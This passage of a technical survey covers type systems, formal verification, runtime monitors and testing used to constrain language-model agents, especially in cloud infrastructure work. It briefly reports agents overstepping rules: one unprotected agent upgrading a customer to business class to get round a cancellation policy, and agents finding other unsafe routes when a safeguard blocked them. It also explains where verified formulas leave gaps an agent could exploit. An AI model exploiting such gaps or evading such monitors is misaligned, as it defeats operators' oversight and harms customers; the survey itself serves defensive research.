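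The type checker blocked these attacks by forcing every program to use LIO, an existing library that labels data by its source and stops a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. A program that passes the type checker can therefore still stop halfway with a policy error. That is a nuisance in a messaging app, but an infrastructure program that stopped after deleting a machine and before creating its replacement would cause an outage.

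Pact (Programmatic Agent Control Types), a small language presented in June 2026, lets a model produce types and restrictions as well as code. For example, a tool call might return a type that limits the form of later data. Pact checks each new type, sub-workflow or restriction against the surrounding program as soon as the model produces it. A recovery mechanism lets long tasks continue after an error. Its developers report that Pact uses just over a third of the output tokens and half the running time of versions that rely on assertions, which are conditions tested during execution.

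### The effect on task success

Safety checks are less attractive if they stop an agent from finishing its work. The table compares TACIT and LACUNA with an ordinary tool-calling agent that lacks their checks, and ELBA with the same system without the policy.

| System | Tasks | Model | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | τ²-bench retail (customer service) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
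| TACIT | SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench, four domains | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| LACUNA | τ²-bench, four domains | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |
| ELBA | AgentDojo Slack, simulated worst case | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| ELBA | AgentDojo Slack, simulated worst case | Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.2% | 40.0% |

TACIT improved the results in all six of its τ²-bench comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the clearer structure of typed results and the compiler's error messages. With DeepSeek, LACUNA's success rate on the 392 τ²-bench tasks was 14 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par" on the benchmark.

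Type checking alone probably doesn't explain LACUNA's loss, since TACIT also makes agents write checked Scala. LACUNA changes more, because it treats each customer message as a new gap in one long program. It also depends heavily on the model's skill at writing Scala. The compiler rejected 3.2% of Gemini's code for the retail tasks and 89% for the telecommunications tasks.

ELBA's loss came instead from its policy, which also blocked legitimate work. Its models rarely had trouble with the types, needing an average of 0.13 retries per run. CaMeL, an earlier defence that writes the whole program before it reads any data, did worse. Under an ordinary attack with Opus 4.7 and policies on, it completed 24 of 105 tasks, while ELBA completed 52.

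These losses matter less for the twelve machines than they would for a customer-service agent. If the checker rejects a program during preparation, the agent can try again while the machines keep running.

### Types that fix the order of calls

The types described so far would accept a program that deletes a machine before saving its image. Session types can prevent this by describing the permitted order of calls. *Concordat* (2026) applies them to an agent by offering the model only the calls that the protocol allows at each turn. An ordinary agent using GPT-4.1 broke a rule about confirmation in 26% of airline tasks with insistent customers, and the benchmark's scoring missed most of these violations. The Concordat agent never broke the rule and completed a comparable share of tasks.

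A fixed program can get a similar guarantee if each stage of the conversion has its own type:

```
save_image(m: Standard) -> Saved
delete_machine(s: Saved) -> ImageOnly
create_spot_machine(i: ImageOnly) -> Spot
```

Here the program can delete a machine only after `save_image` has returned a `Saved` value. The rule is stricter than Azure's own, and the author has to write the functions that impose it. But the `Saved` value remains in the program after the deletion, so the program could pass it to `delete_machine` again. Linear types would prevent this by requiring the program to use such a value exactly once. Zhou and colleagues mention them as a possible extension of their system.

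### A planning problem as a type

A dependent type can contain values, such as the machine an image came from or the region a machine is in. It can therefore express one of the rules Zodiac mined, that a machine and its network card must share a region. Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues use dependent types in *Proof-Carrying Plans* to express an entire planning problem. They write in Agda, a language based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a logical statement as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. Checking the program's type therefore checks the proof.

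The type of a plan has the form `start ⇝ goal`, where both sides are lists of facts. A plan has that type if it is valid in the sense of the previous section. The checker requires a proof of this at every step.

In their example, a robot has to stack block a on block b and block b on block c. At the start, all three blocks are on the table with nothing on top of them, and the robot's hand is empty. To pick up b, the robot's hand must be empty and b must be on the table with nothing on top of it. These conditions hold, so the first rule allows the action. The new state records that the robot is holding b, and the facts about a and c stay the same. After three more actions, the state contains both facts in the goal, and the plan can end. Schwaab and colleagues also use Agda to check a proof that their typing rules are sound.

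The conversion of one machine fits the same form:

```
convert : (m exists) ⇝ (spot copy of m exists)
convert = save_image m; delete_machine m; create_spot_machine m; halt

start                        m exists
after save_image m           m exists, image of m exists
after delete_machine m       image of m exists
after create_spot_machine m  image of m exists, spot copy of m exists
```

The last state contains the goal, so the plan has the required type. If the deletion came first, the checker would reject the plan, as the set comparison did in the previous section.

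The author has to write every fact, the preconditions and effects of every action, the goal, and a derivation that shows how the rules apply, which is far more than the other kinds of type require. The formulas contain no variables, so three actions on twelve machines need 36 definitions, although software could generate them. Plans in this language can't branch and actions can't have alternative effects, so the author can't express that `create_spot_machine` might fail for lack of spare capacity. A plan that passes solves the problem as the author modelled it, but deleting a machine can still delete a data disk that the model omits.

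### The wrong machine and the missing quota

Zhao and colleagues list "Well-typed is not correct" among LACUNA's limitations, and Odersky and colleagues exclude correctness from TACIT's goals. With the identifier types above, `create_spot_machine` returns a `MachineId` and `delete_machine` accepts one, so a program that creates the spot machine and then mistakenly deletes it instead of another machine passes the check. An author who foresaw this could declare separate types for standard and spot machines. But if an engineer puts the payroll server on the list of machines to convert, no type distinguishes it from the other standard machines.

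The type checker also misses the quota shortage. The signature of `create_spot_machine` is the same for every call and doesn't include the limit of 40 virtual CPUs, so the checker accepts all twelve calls, which together need 48. Capabilities don't help either, because the program has permission to create each machine.

An author could encode the quota in the planning problem by declaring ten free slots of 4 virtual CPUs each and making every creation use one. After ten creations no slot would be left, and Agda would reject a plan with an eleventh. Zhao and colleagues suggest refinement types as a less laborious option for future versions of LACUNA. These attach a condition, such as a numerical limit, to an ordinary type and leave the proof to an automated verifier. With either method, someone must first learn that the quota exists and write it down.

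## Proving that every run of the program obeys the rules

A verifier can catch the quota shortage that the type checker misses, because it tracks what earlier calls have changed. It starts from the facts that hold before the program runs and works through the text call by call. At each call, it checks that the facts so far guarantee the call's precondition, then adds the postcondition to those facts. The verifier follows every branch and, wherever a run can end, checks that the facts guarantee the specification.

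The verifier treats each real value, such as a machine's name or the number of virtual CPUs in use, as an unknown that can be anything the facts allow. One proof therefore covers every run that the contracts permit.

### A cancellation plan that skips a check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to plans written by a language model. The model writes each plan as a state machine with guards, and the automated verifier Dafny checks it before the agent calls any tool.

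In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, cancels it if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. The airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip, but the plan omits this check. The airline's software doesn't enforce the policy, so it would cancel the reservation anyway.

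Soteria, built by He and colleagues, checks such a plan for contract satisfaction, progress and policy compliance. In the formulas below, `known(s)` stands for all the facts the verifier has collected when the plan reaches state `s`, `g` is the guard on a branch, and `=>` means "implies".

Contract satisfaction means that every call to a tool `a` meets that tool's precondition:

```
known(s) and g  =>  pre(a)
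```

After the call, the verifier carries the facts forward to the next state:

```
known(next) = known(s) and g and post(a)
```

If several branches lead to the same state, a run may have arrived by any of them, so the verifier joins the facts from each branch with "or".

Progress means that the plan can't get stuck. Some combination of values must make `known(s)` true, because otherwise no run could ever reach `s`. At least one of the guards on the ways out must also hold:

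```
known(s)  =>  g1 or g2 or ... or gn
```

The cancellation plan passes this check. Its two guards are "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", so one of them is always true.

Policy compliance concerns the whole sequence of calls. The airline's rule becomes a formula:

```
for every call c to cancel_reservation
there is a call d to check_not_flown such that
    d comes before c
    d.reservation = c.reservation
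    d.result = true
```

To check it, the verifier keeps notes that exist only in the proof. They include a step counter and a log of the relevant calls with their arguments and results. At every end state, the facts and the log must together imply the rule:

```
known(end) and log  =>  rule
```

On the path where the faulty plan cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no call to `check_not_flown`, so there is no `d` and the formula is false. Soteria rejects the plan and sends the model the name of the broken rule, and the model tries again.

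The notes also record which results went into each variable. This lets Soteria enforce a rule that a refund amount must come from the reservation and not be made up by the model. However, the notes show only that the lookup contributed to the amount, so a plan that refunded twice the price would also pass.

### Twelve machines and room for ten

The draft program for the twelve machines can go through the same checks, using the contracts from the section on rules. Suppose the company's rule is that no run may delete a machine without a saved image of that machine. The verifier assumes that a call changes nothing its contract doesn't mention. For a machine `m` without a data disk, it collects these facts:

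```
start of the pass         m exists, m is standard
after save_image(m)       m exists, m is standard, image of m exists
after delete_machine(m)   image of m exists
```

`delete_machine` requires an existing standard machine, and the facts that hold after `save_image` guarantee that there is one. Those facts also include the image's existence, so the program obeys the company's rule.

The next call, `create_spot_machine`, also requires `spot_used + 4 <= spot_limit`. Whether this holds depends on how many machines the loop has already converted. Soteria avoids loops by rejecting any plan that can return to an earlier state. With a fixed list, the author could write out the pass twelve times instead of using a loop. A verifier that accepts loops needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass.

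The invariant here is that `spot_used = 4k` after `k` conversions. It holds at the start, when `k` is 0 and the company is using none of its spot quota, and each conversion adds 4. That leaves 40 − 4k virtual CPUs, and the next creation meets its precondition only if:

```
4k + 4 <= 40,   which means   k <= 9
```

So the first ten creations are fine. Before the eleventh, `k` is 10 and no quota remains. The verifier can report the failure as a counterexample, a specific run that breaks a condition:

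```
spot_used = 40, spot_limit = 40
save_image(machine-11)           -> image-11
delete_machine(machine-11)       -> done
create_spot_machine(image-11)    needs 40 + 4 <= 40, which is false
```

This run obeys the company's rule because `image-11` exists. If the specification had contained only that rule and the contract had left out the quota, the program would have passed verification.

The agent can repair the program with a guard just before the deletion:

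```
    image = save_image(machine, kind=specialized)
    quota = read_spot_quota()
    if quota.used + 4 > quota.limit:
        stop and report the machines not yet converted
    delete_machine(machine)
    new = create_spot_machine(image)
```

When the verifier runs again, it follows two branches. If the program stops, it hasn't deleted the current machine. If it continues, the guard has established that `spot_used + 4 <= spot_limit`. Under the contract for `delete_machine`, deletion leaves `spot_used` unchanged, so the condition still holds when the program creates the spot machine. This argument doesn't depend on the numbers 12 and 40, so the proof covers any list of 4-CPU machines and any quota, as long as nobody else uses up the quota between the check and the creation of the spot machine.

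With the guard, the program converts ten machines and stops at the eleventh. This is safe, but it leaves two standard machines running and one image that nobody needs. The company would probably prefer to compare the total of 48 with the quota before starting, then ask Microsoft for a higher quota or choose which ten machines to convert.

The contract for `create_spot_machine` still leaves out failures caused by a lack of spare capacity. If the author adds such a failure as a possible result and requires every listed machine to exist in some form at the end, the verifier will find a counterexample on the first machine that a quota guard can't remove. The company could accept a weaker rule, under which the image must survive and the program must alert an engineer. Creating the spot machine before deleting the standard one would remove the counterexample, but none of the three exploration runs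 tried this, and it would briefly put two copies of the machine on the network.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks came from τ²-bench, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files, documents and a terminal. They compared Soteria with the same models working unprotected and with three other safeguards. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check each call against written rules.

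Soteria had no recorded violations with any of the four models, while the alternatives avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed without a violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
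| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria includes a monitor that checks every call during execution and blocks any that would break one of the formulas. The evaluation found no violations, but it counted only violations of those same formulas. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones. The absence of violations therefore shows that the monitor works, but is little evidence that the formulas capture the policies.

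The gains in completed tasks are more informative, though they vary. On Toolathlon, Soteria finished fewer than one task in five. Without protection, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of those tasks, counting runs that broke the rules, so enforcing the rules also prevented some useful work. Most of the figures come from one attempt per task. In a further test, He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts to repair a plan instead of the main test's eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

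They also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the number of violations, followed by the success rate.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 (44%) | 27 (32%) |
| With verification | 10 (46%) | 24 (32%) |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 12 (50%) | 22 (38%) |
| With the monitor as well | 0 (60%) | 0 (62%) |

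Verification before execution removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. The main reason is probably that a language model still carries out the plan. Soteria shows the model the remaining steps as a flowchart, but the model can call any tool, and a proof about the plan doesn't cover calls outside it. Soteria also goes ahead with partly verified plans when the model runs out of attempts to repair them.

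On infrastructure, ordinary software would execute the approved program and couldn't depart from it in this way, so the experiment probably understates how useful a proof would be there. Soteria's strict mode is closer to that setup. It accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan doesn't allow at that point, even a harmless lookup. He and colleagues recommend strict mode for work in which departing from the plan is unacceptable, but their results come from the looser mode.

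The plan still helped in the looser mode, because it gave the agent a next step after the monitor blocked a call. Without such guidance, agents can finish very little when their calls are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

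Reusable sub-plans made verification much more practical. A sub-plan handles one standard procedure, such as a cancellation, and has its own contract. Soteria verifies it once, and a larger plan can then call it like any other tool. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed all the checks within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything as a single plan. Converting one machine would be a natural sub-plan, with a contract specifying that it uses 4 virtual CPUs of spot quota.

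### Asking the agent for a proof

Dafny has to find each proof by itself, and it may run out of time even when a plan is correct. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that the agent supply the proof along with the plan. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it takes a lot of ingenuity. The operator then has to trust only the checker, which would reject a false proof whether the model produced it by mistake or to deceive. Java similarly checks compiled code before running it, no matter who compiled it.

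Meijer's article contains worked examples but no measurements. In the most useful example, an agent has to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. It has a tool that deletes every file matching a pattern, so it calls the tool once with `*.txt`. If the specification requires only that the two files no longer exist, the proof that the plan satisfies it is valid, even though the plan also deletes every other text file.

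The remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. Here, the tool's contract must state that files outside the pattern are unaffected, and the specification must require that every file except the two survives. The plan with `*.txt` then fails verification.

The proof for the twelve machines also relied on a frame condition, the assumption that a call changes only what its contract mentions. The contract for `save_image` states that the machine still exists afterwards, but not that it is still a standard machine, which `delete_machine` requires. Without the frame condition, the verifier would reject the program at the call to `delete_machine`. The assumption is convenient but risky, because the verifier treats anything a contract omits as unchanged. If saving an image took the machine offline and the contract omitted this, the verifier would still treat the machine as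 running.

### Proving a filter instead of a plan

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove something smaller. Their system has a language model write a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, for instance by refusing to send email outside the company. The model also writes the function's precondition and postcondition. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the statement that computer scientists call a Hoare triple:

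```
{pre} function {post}
```

If `pre` is true when the function starts, the function will finish and `post` will then be true. The function examines each action before the agent performs it.

The proof covers the function but not the agent's plan. A filter like this could check that an image exists before each deletion, but it would not stop the eleventh deletion unless someone had included the quota in its rules. The operator would discover a bad plan only after part of it had run. Another language model also extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text, and it can pass the wrong recipient to a correct function.

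Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a set of attacks against agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an average of 53.5% of attacks succeeded without protection. The rate fell to about 10% after the model wrote the filter, and clarifying the request and testing the code reduced it to zero. The formal proof came after these steps, so it had no attacks left to prevent. Asking a language model whether each action was allowed also stopped every attack, but the agents then completed 40.2% of their tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. The experiment supports careful filters, but it can't show whether proving them correct adds anything.

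Nguyen's *VerAct* argues for keeping the checks out of the language model. In its system, a model proposes actions and symbolic software checks them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded in 80.1% and recorded no violations of its constraints. Having language models verify actions themselves made performance 41% worse, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. Detecting the quota shortage requires the same kind of reasoning, because the shortage is a sum that builds up over a sequence of steps. As with Soteria, the absence of violations covers only the constraints that somebody encoded.

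### When the proof is right and the rule is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a valid proof can still miss violations if the contracts or specifications behind it are wrong. Soteria's formulas show how easily a rule can lose part of its meaning. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount in both cases, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

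The cancellation formula has a more serious gap. In one unprotected run, an agent upgraded a customer to business class because the policy allows business passengers to cancel. The run received full marks on the benchmark. He et al. describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, yet their formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that the customer hasn't flown, and then cancel without violating the formula.

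A program can also obey a rule trivially. For example, one that never deletes anything obeys the rule about images. Contradictory contracts are a worse problem, because anything follows from a contradiction. If one contract implies that a machine exists after a call and another implies that it doesn't, the verifier can "prove" whatever the specification requires. Soteria's progress check catches many of these contradictions, because they make `known(s)` impossible and the verifier reports a state that no run can reach.

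Wrong contracts are harder to detect before execution. Soteria's monitor compares each call's result with the postcondition and aborts if they don't match, which is too late if the call deleted something.

The usual reply is that people should check the rules. He and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas and then reviewed them by hand, which took a few hours for each benchmark. They also went through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changes had at least one formula. This check finds clauses that everyone forgot, but it would miss the error in the compensation rule because that clause has a formula.

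Examples are a better way to find such errors. An engineer may read past a missing condition in a formula but is likely to object to a sample run in which the airline pays $100 for a delay. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) provides some evidence that people need this kind of help. It describes a tool that summarises, in readable form, which requests a cloud access policy allows, and measures how closely each summary matches the policy. When people reviewed changes to policies, the summaries raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%. A person's approval of a raw formula may therefore be much weaker evidence that the formula is correct than it seems.

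### How accurately language models write formulas

If a language model drafts the rules, the number of errors left for people to find depends on how well it translates English into logic. Published figures vary widely. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates sentences into a logic for the order of events, reports 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. Its method has several generators propose formulas and uses the differences in meaning between the formulas to steer the generators towards one answer.

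Much of the gap probably comes from the sentences. Before the test, the NeuroSTAR team removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Nobody does this for a company's policies, which may well resemble the sentences the team removed.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, compared two ways of checking short plans written in English. In the first, GPT-5 translated each plan into a formal model and a goal, which a model checker (software that explores a system's possible states) then tested. This gave the right verdict in 95.9% of cases, excluding the 6.9% in which the checker returned no usable verdict. In the second, GPT-5 judged the plans directly and was right in 99.6% of cases. GPT-4o was also more accurate when it judged the plans directly, at 80.4% compared with 52.1% with translation.

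These results are the opposite of Nguyen's, possibly because checking a short plan is easier than keeping running totals over a long episode. They are still a warning that a formal step can introduce more errors than it removes. Its advantage is that it produces a formula that an engineer can inspect, correct and reuse for the next program, whereas a direct verdict from a model has to be taken on trust each time.

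Ramani and colleagues also found formal models that passed the checker without fully reflecting the plan. A correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation is correct. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) illustrates this by reversing a "greater than" sign. Each version of the formula is true for some values, so a solver reports both as satisfiable. The same mistake in the company's quota rule would turn "usage must stay below the limit" into "usage must stay above it", and a solver would accept either one as consistent.

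*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a way to check for such mistakes without a reference answer. A model formalises a sentence, translates the formula back into English and then formalises that English again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the method identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if the model drops a condition in the first translation, both formulas will lack it.

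### From a company policy to a formula

Yang and colleagues wanted companies to turn their written policies into specifications, and several systems now attempt this. *PolicyGuard* (2026) first splits a policy into self-contained units, then turns each into a card that states when a document breaks the rule. The first drafts of these cards tend to copy the wording of the policy's examples, so *PolicyGuard* rewrites them to capture the effect the policy forbids, and then produces formal logic.

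The language a rule is translated into depends on what the rule controls. *ARPaCCino* (2025) translates policies into Rego, a language for checking configuration, and applies them to infrastructure-as-code files. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding whether to permit a request, and generates each policy's vocabulary from the definitions of the agent's tools so that a rule can't refer to an operation that doesn't exist. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a specification for each rule, then code to check the rule and a proof in Lean that the code matches the specification. The proof rules out mistakes in the code, but the specification could still be wrong because a language model wrote it.

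*VERAFI* (2025) describes a method that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues developed in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). Amazon has put the method into a commercial product. The method stores each formal rule alongside an ordinary English version that the policy's owner can read. The owner still needs some assurance that the two versions match.

Suppose the company's policy contains the sentence "Nobody may remove a server unless we can restore it." To formalise it, an engineer or a model has to decide which operations count as removing and restoring, which machine the image must come from, and when it must exist. One result is:

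```
for every call d = delete_machine(m)
there is an earlier call s = save_image(m)
    whose image still exists when d happens
```

The program for the twelve machines satisfies this formula. But it saves each machine's image while the machine is still running and deletes the machine a little later. The image lacks anything the machine wrote in between, so the program breaks the policy if "restore" means getting everything back.

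*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that exposes such ambiguities by producing several formal versions of the same requirement and checking whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, the English can be read in more than one way. A solver could then show the engineer a run that one version permits and another forbids, such as a batch job that finishes after the image is saved but before the deletion. The weaker reading is probably good enough for work that can be rerun. For a database, the program would have to stop the machine before saving the image, and its author would need a contract for the stop operation.

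VeriGuard asks the user questions like this, but when nobody is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation itself. This is a poor way to decide what a company means by "restore", because the proof will look equally convincing under either interpretation.

Laws raise a further difficulty because they often refer to things the formal language has no words for. This was the main obstacle when the NeuroSTAR team tried to formalise driving law. Data protection rules would cause a similar problem in the cloud. A program can read which region a disk is in, but `read_machine` doesn't report whether the disk holds personal data. Somebody has to record that, perhaps as a tag on the disk, and any proof about personal data then depends on the tags being accurate.

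## Testing the program before release

The proof about the conversion program depends on contracts that may be wrong. For example, if saving an image took the machine offline and the contract left this out, the proof wouldn't account for it. One run on a test machine would expose the error if someone checked the machine's status before and after the call. Testing can help correct a contract this way, but it covers only the cases that somebody runs.

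Engineers usually start with the cheapest tests, so that a misspelt field doesn't waste an hour of real deployment.

### Format checks and simulated responses

The quickest checks read the program or its configuration files without running anything. A format checker looks for errors such as bad indentation or a missing bracket. A linter looks for known mistakes, such as an attribute that the provider doesn't offer. For Terraform files, the command `terraform validate` compares each resource with the attributes its plug-in permits. None of these checks can confirm that an image with a correctly written name exists, or that the quota allows another machine.

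A unit test runs the program, or part of it, against simulated responses called mocks. For example, the mock for `create_spot_machine` could return a quota error, and the test would check that the program stops and alerts an engineer. This shows how the program handles a given response, but not whether Azure would send it. If whoever writes the mock doesn't know about the quota, the mock will report success no matter how many machines the program requests.

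Realistic mocks take a lot of work. Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi (2024) explain in *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* that a mock has to validate the configuration it receives and return plausible details of the new resource, which can easily take more code than the program itself. They found unit tests in only 118 of 12,945 public Pulumi projects from August 2022, or about 1%.

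### Tests that generate their own cases

In property-based testing, the author writes a statement that should always be true, and software generates many inputs to look for one that makes it false. A suitable property for the conversion program is that every machine on the list still exists after the run, as either a standard or a spot machine. The software could vary the number of machines, the quota and which machines have fixed addresses.

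The draft without the quota guard breaks this property whenever the quota runs out. Many testing tools then simplify, or "shrink", the failing case. Here they might reduce it to one machine and a quota of zero, which makes the cause obvious. This works only if the mock enforces the quota, just as the proof needed the quota in a contract. Unlike the proof, generated tests run the program's actual code, including any parts that a verifier can't analyse.

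Sokolowski and colleagues built ProTI to remove most of the manual work. It replaces every resource in a Pulumi program written in TypeScript with a mock. The mock checks the resource's configuration against the types that Pulumi publishes and generates random values for the details the cloud would return. Developers can add narrower rules where the published types are too broad.

An example program used to test ProTI publishes a web page that shows a random word from a list of three. The program requests a random number from 0 to 3, but the list positions run from 0 to 2, so it crashes if it gets a 3. In ten repetitions, ProTI found the error every time, in 7.6 seconds on average. A unit test with a simple mock always missed it. Full deployments took 58 seconds on average and found it only occasionally, because the number was usually one that worked.

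ProTI also raised a false alarm about the corrected program. Pulumi describes the random value only as a number, so ProTI tested the program with fractions and numbers outside the requested range. Adding a rule that limited the value to valid positions removed the false alarm.

Sokolowski and colleagues then ran ProTI on 6,081 public programs. It could test 40% of them without changes and reported a problem in 68% of those. The most common causes were an incomplete setup (659 programs), a failure in the mocking (468) and a missing type definition (416). Many of the problems were therefore not bugs in the infrastructure. ProTI found invalid resource configurations in 58 programs. Nobody had a list of the real bugs in this collection, so the experiment doesn't show how many ProTI missed or how many of its reports were wrong.

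Random testing is also unlikely to reach a branch that requires a specific value. *Hybrid Fuzzing of Infrastructure as Code Programs* (Coppa, Sokolowski and Salvaneschi, 2025) describes a program that creates a second machine only if the first one's state is "running". Pulumi declares the state as text, so ProTI would have to generate that exact word by chance. The paper's tool, HIT, records the condition at each branch that a run didn't take, then uses a constraint solver to find a value that would take that branch. The paper reports that HIT reaches more of the code than earlier tools.

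### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a program would do, without changing anything. The command `terraform plan` lists the resources Terraform would create, change or destroy. If the company managed its twelve machines with Terraform, the plan could show that Terraform was about to destroy and recreate all twelve, which would alert an engineer who expected only a setting to change. But Azure applies the spot quota only when asked to create a machine, so the plan would not show the shortage.

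A dry run also can't check code that depends on a value the cloud supplies only after creating a resource. Pulumi's dry run skips such code, so it missed the crash in the random-word program.

A script that calls Azure directly has no built-in dry run, but its author can add a mode that carries out the reads and prints every other call instead of sending it. For the twelve machines, this mode would give a misleading result even if the program had its quota guard. The dry run creates no spot machines, so every quota read shows that none of the 40 virtual CPUs are in use. The guard passes twelve times, and the printout shows twelve conversions. To find the shortage, the dry run has to add 4 to the usage after each simulated creation, as the contract specifies. The dry run's result can also go out of date if anyone changes the resources before the real run.

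### Deployment in a test account

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors remain after the early checks. Six language models wrote configuration files for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool, in 153 tasks covering 58 Amazon services. Each file went through a format check, then a linter that compared it with CloudFormation's rules, and then deployment in a real Amazon account.

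Of the files that passed the first two stages, 42.7% failed when deployed. The most common error at any stage was a missing value for a parameter, such as the name of a network or an access key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models assumed these resources already existed. A file can also name a machine image that is out of date, which a linter can't detect from the text.

On the first attempt, the models produced a deployable file for an average of 24.6% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues' system, IaCGen, sends each error back to the model and requests a new version, which raised the average to 74.8% within 15 attempts. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the full error message, since telling it only which stage had failed helped much less. When a cloud engineer added hints, every model succeeded on more than 90% of tasks within 25 attempts. But the engineer could consult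 a correct solution, which wouldn't exist for a new job.

The models in this study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so its success rates are out of date. Results from 2026 show how newer models do on the early checks. Jouini (2026) tested models on 186 Terraform tasks in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) reports on 510 files from each model. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026), a language model converted specifications into Terraform files.

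| Source | Model | Passed `validate` | Passed `validate` and `plan` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouini | GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 77.4% |
| *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* | GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% |
| *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* | not given here | not given here | 90%, or 97–99% after one repair |

The methods can't be ranked from these rows because the tasks differ. Newer models do seem better at these checks, since GPT-4o passed `validate` on only 59.1% of Jouini's tasks. But the figures don't cover deployment, so we can't tell from them whether the share of valid files that fail there has fallen below 42.7%.

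Fixing early errors can also expose later ones. Jouini added a check that each plan met the task's requirements, which were written as formal policies. GPT-4o then had up to three chances to correct each file. The number of files failing `validate` fell from 27 to 8, but the number failing the policy check rose from 9 to 14 because more files got that far. When the model could read the policies, only three files failed the policy check, so most of the 14 failures had come from missing information.

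A deployment can succeed without meeting the requirements. Zhang and colleagues checked 51 tasks in detail, and on average only 25.2% of the models' final files contained all the required resources and settings. A well-formed file can also describe a system that never becomes healthy, so *FDE-Bench* (2026) rebuilds each deployment from the submitted files and tests how the system behaves. *InfraBench* (2026) checks the final state of the infrastructure and also audits the agent's actions, which could reveal an unnecessary deletion even when the final state is correct.

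Testing on an emulator can be faster than testing on the real cloud. The benchmark in *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses LocalStack in place of Amazon's cloud, which avoids network delays and limits on the number of requests. However, test results can be wrong where LocalStack lacks a feature or behaves differently from Amazon's cloud.

Even in a real account, a test that is too small can miss a fault. Suppose the company runs the draft without the quota guard in its test subscription, which has a spot quota of 4 virtual CPUs, all unused. The program converts one machine, the new machine has the right settings, and the marker file is on its disk. The test passes because one machine fits within the quota.

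With two machines on the list, the program converts the first, deletes the second and gets a refusal from Azure. The same failure would occur at the eleventh production machine. The company can find it by testing with one more machine than the test quota allows, instead of renting twelve.

### Choosing tests and their author

Repeating the exploration runs would mostly confirm what the agent already knows. A better approach is to list the conditions those runs covered and compare them with an inventory of the production machines. The three exploration runs used running standard machines without data disks and converted one machine at a time. Useful new tests would include:

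- A machine with a data disk, which the program should report and leave unchanged.
- A stopped machine, because the program may save and restore it differently from a running one.
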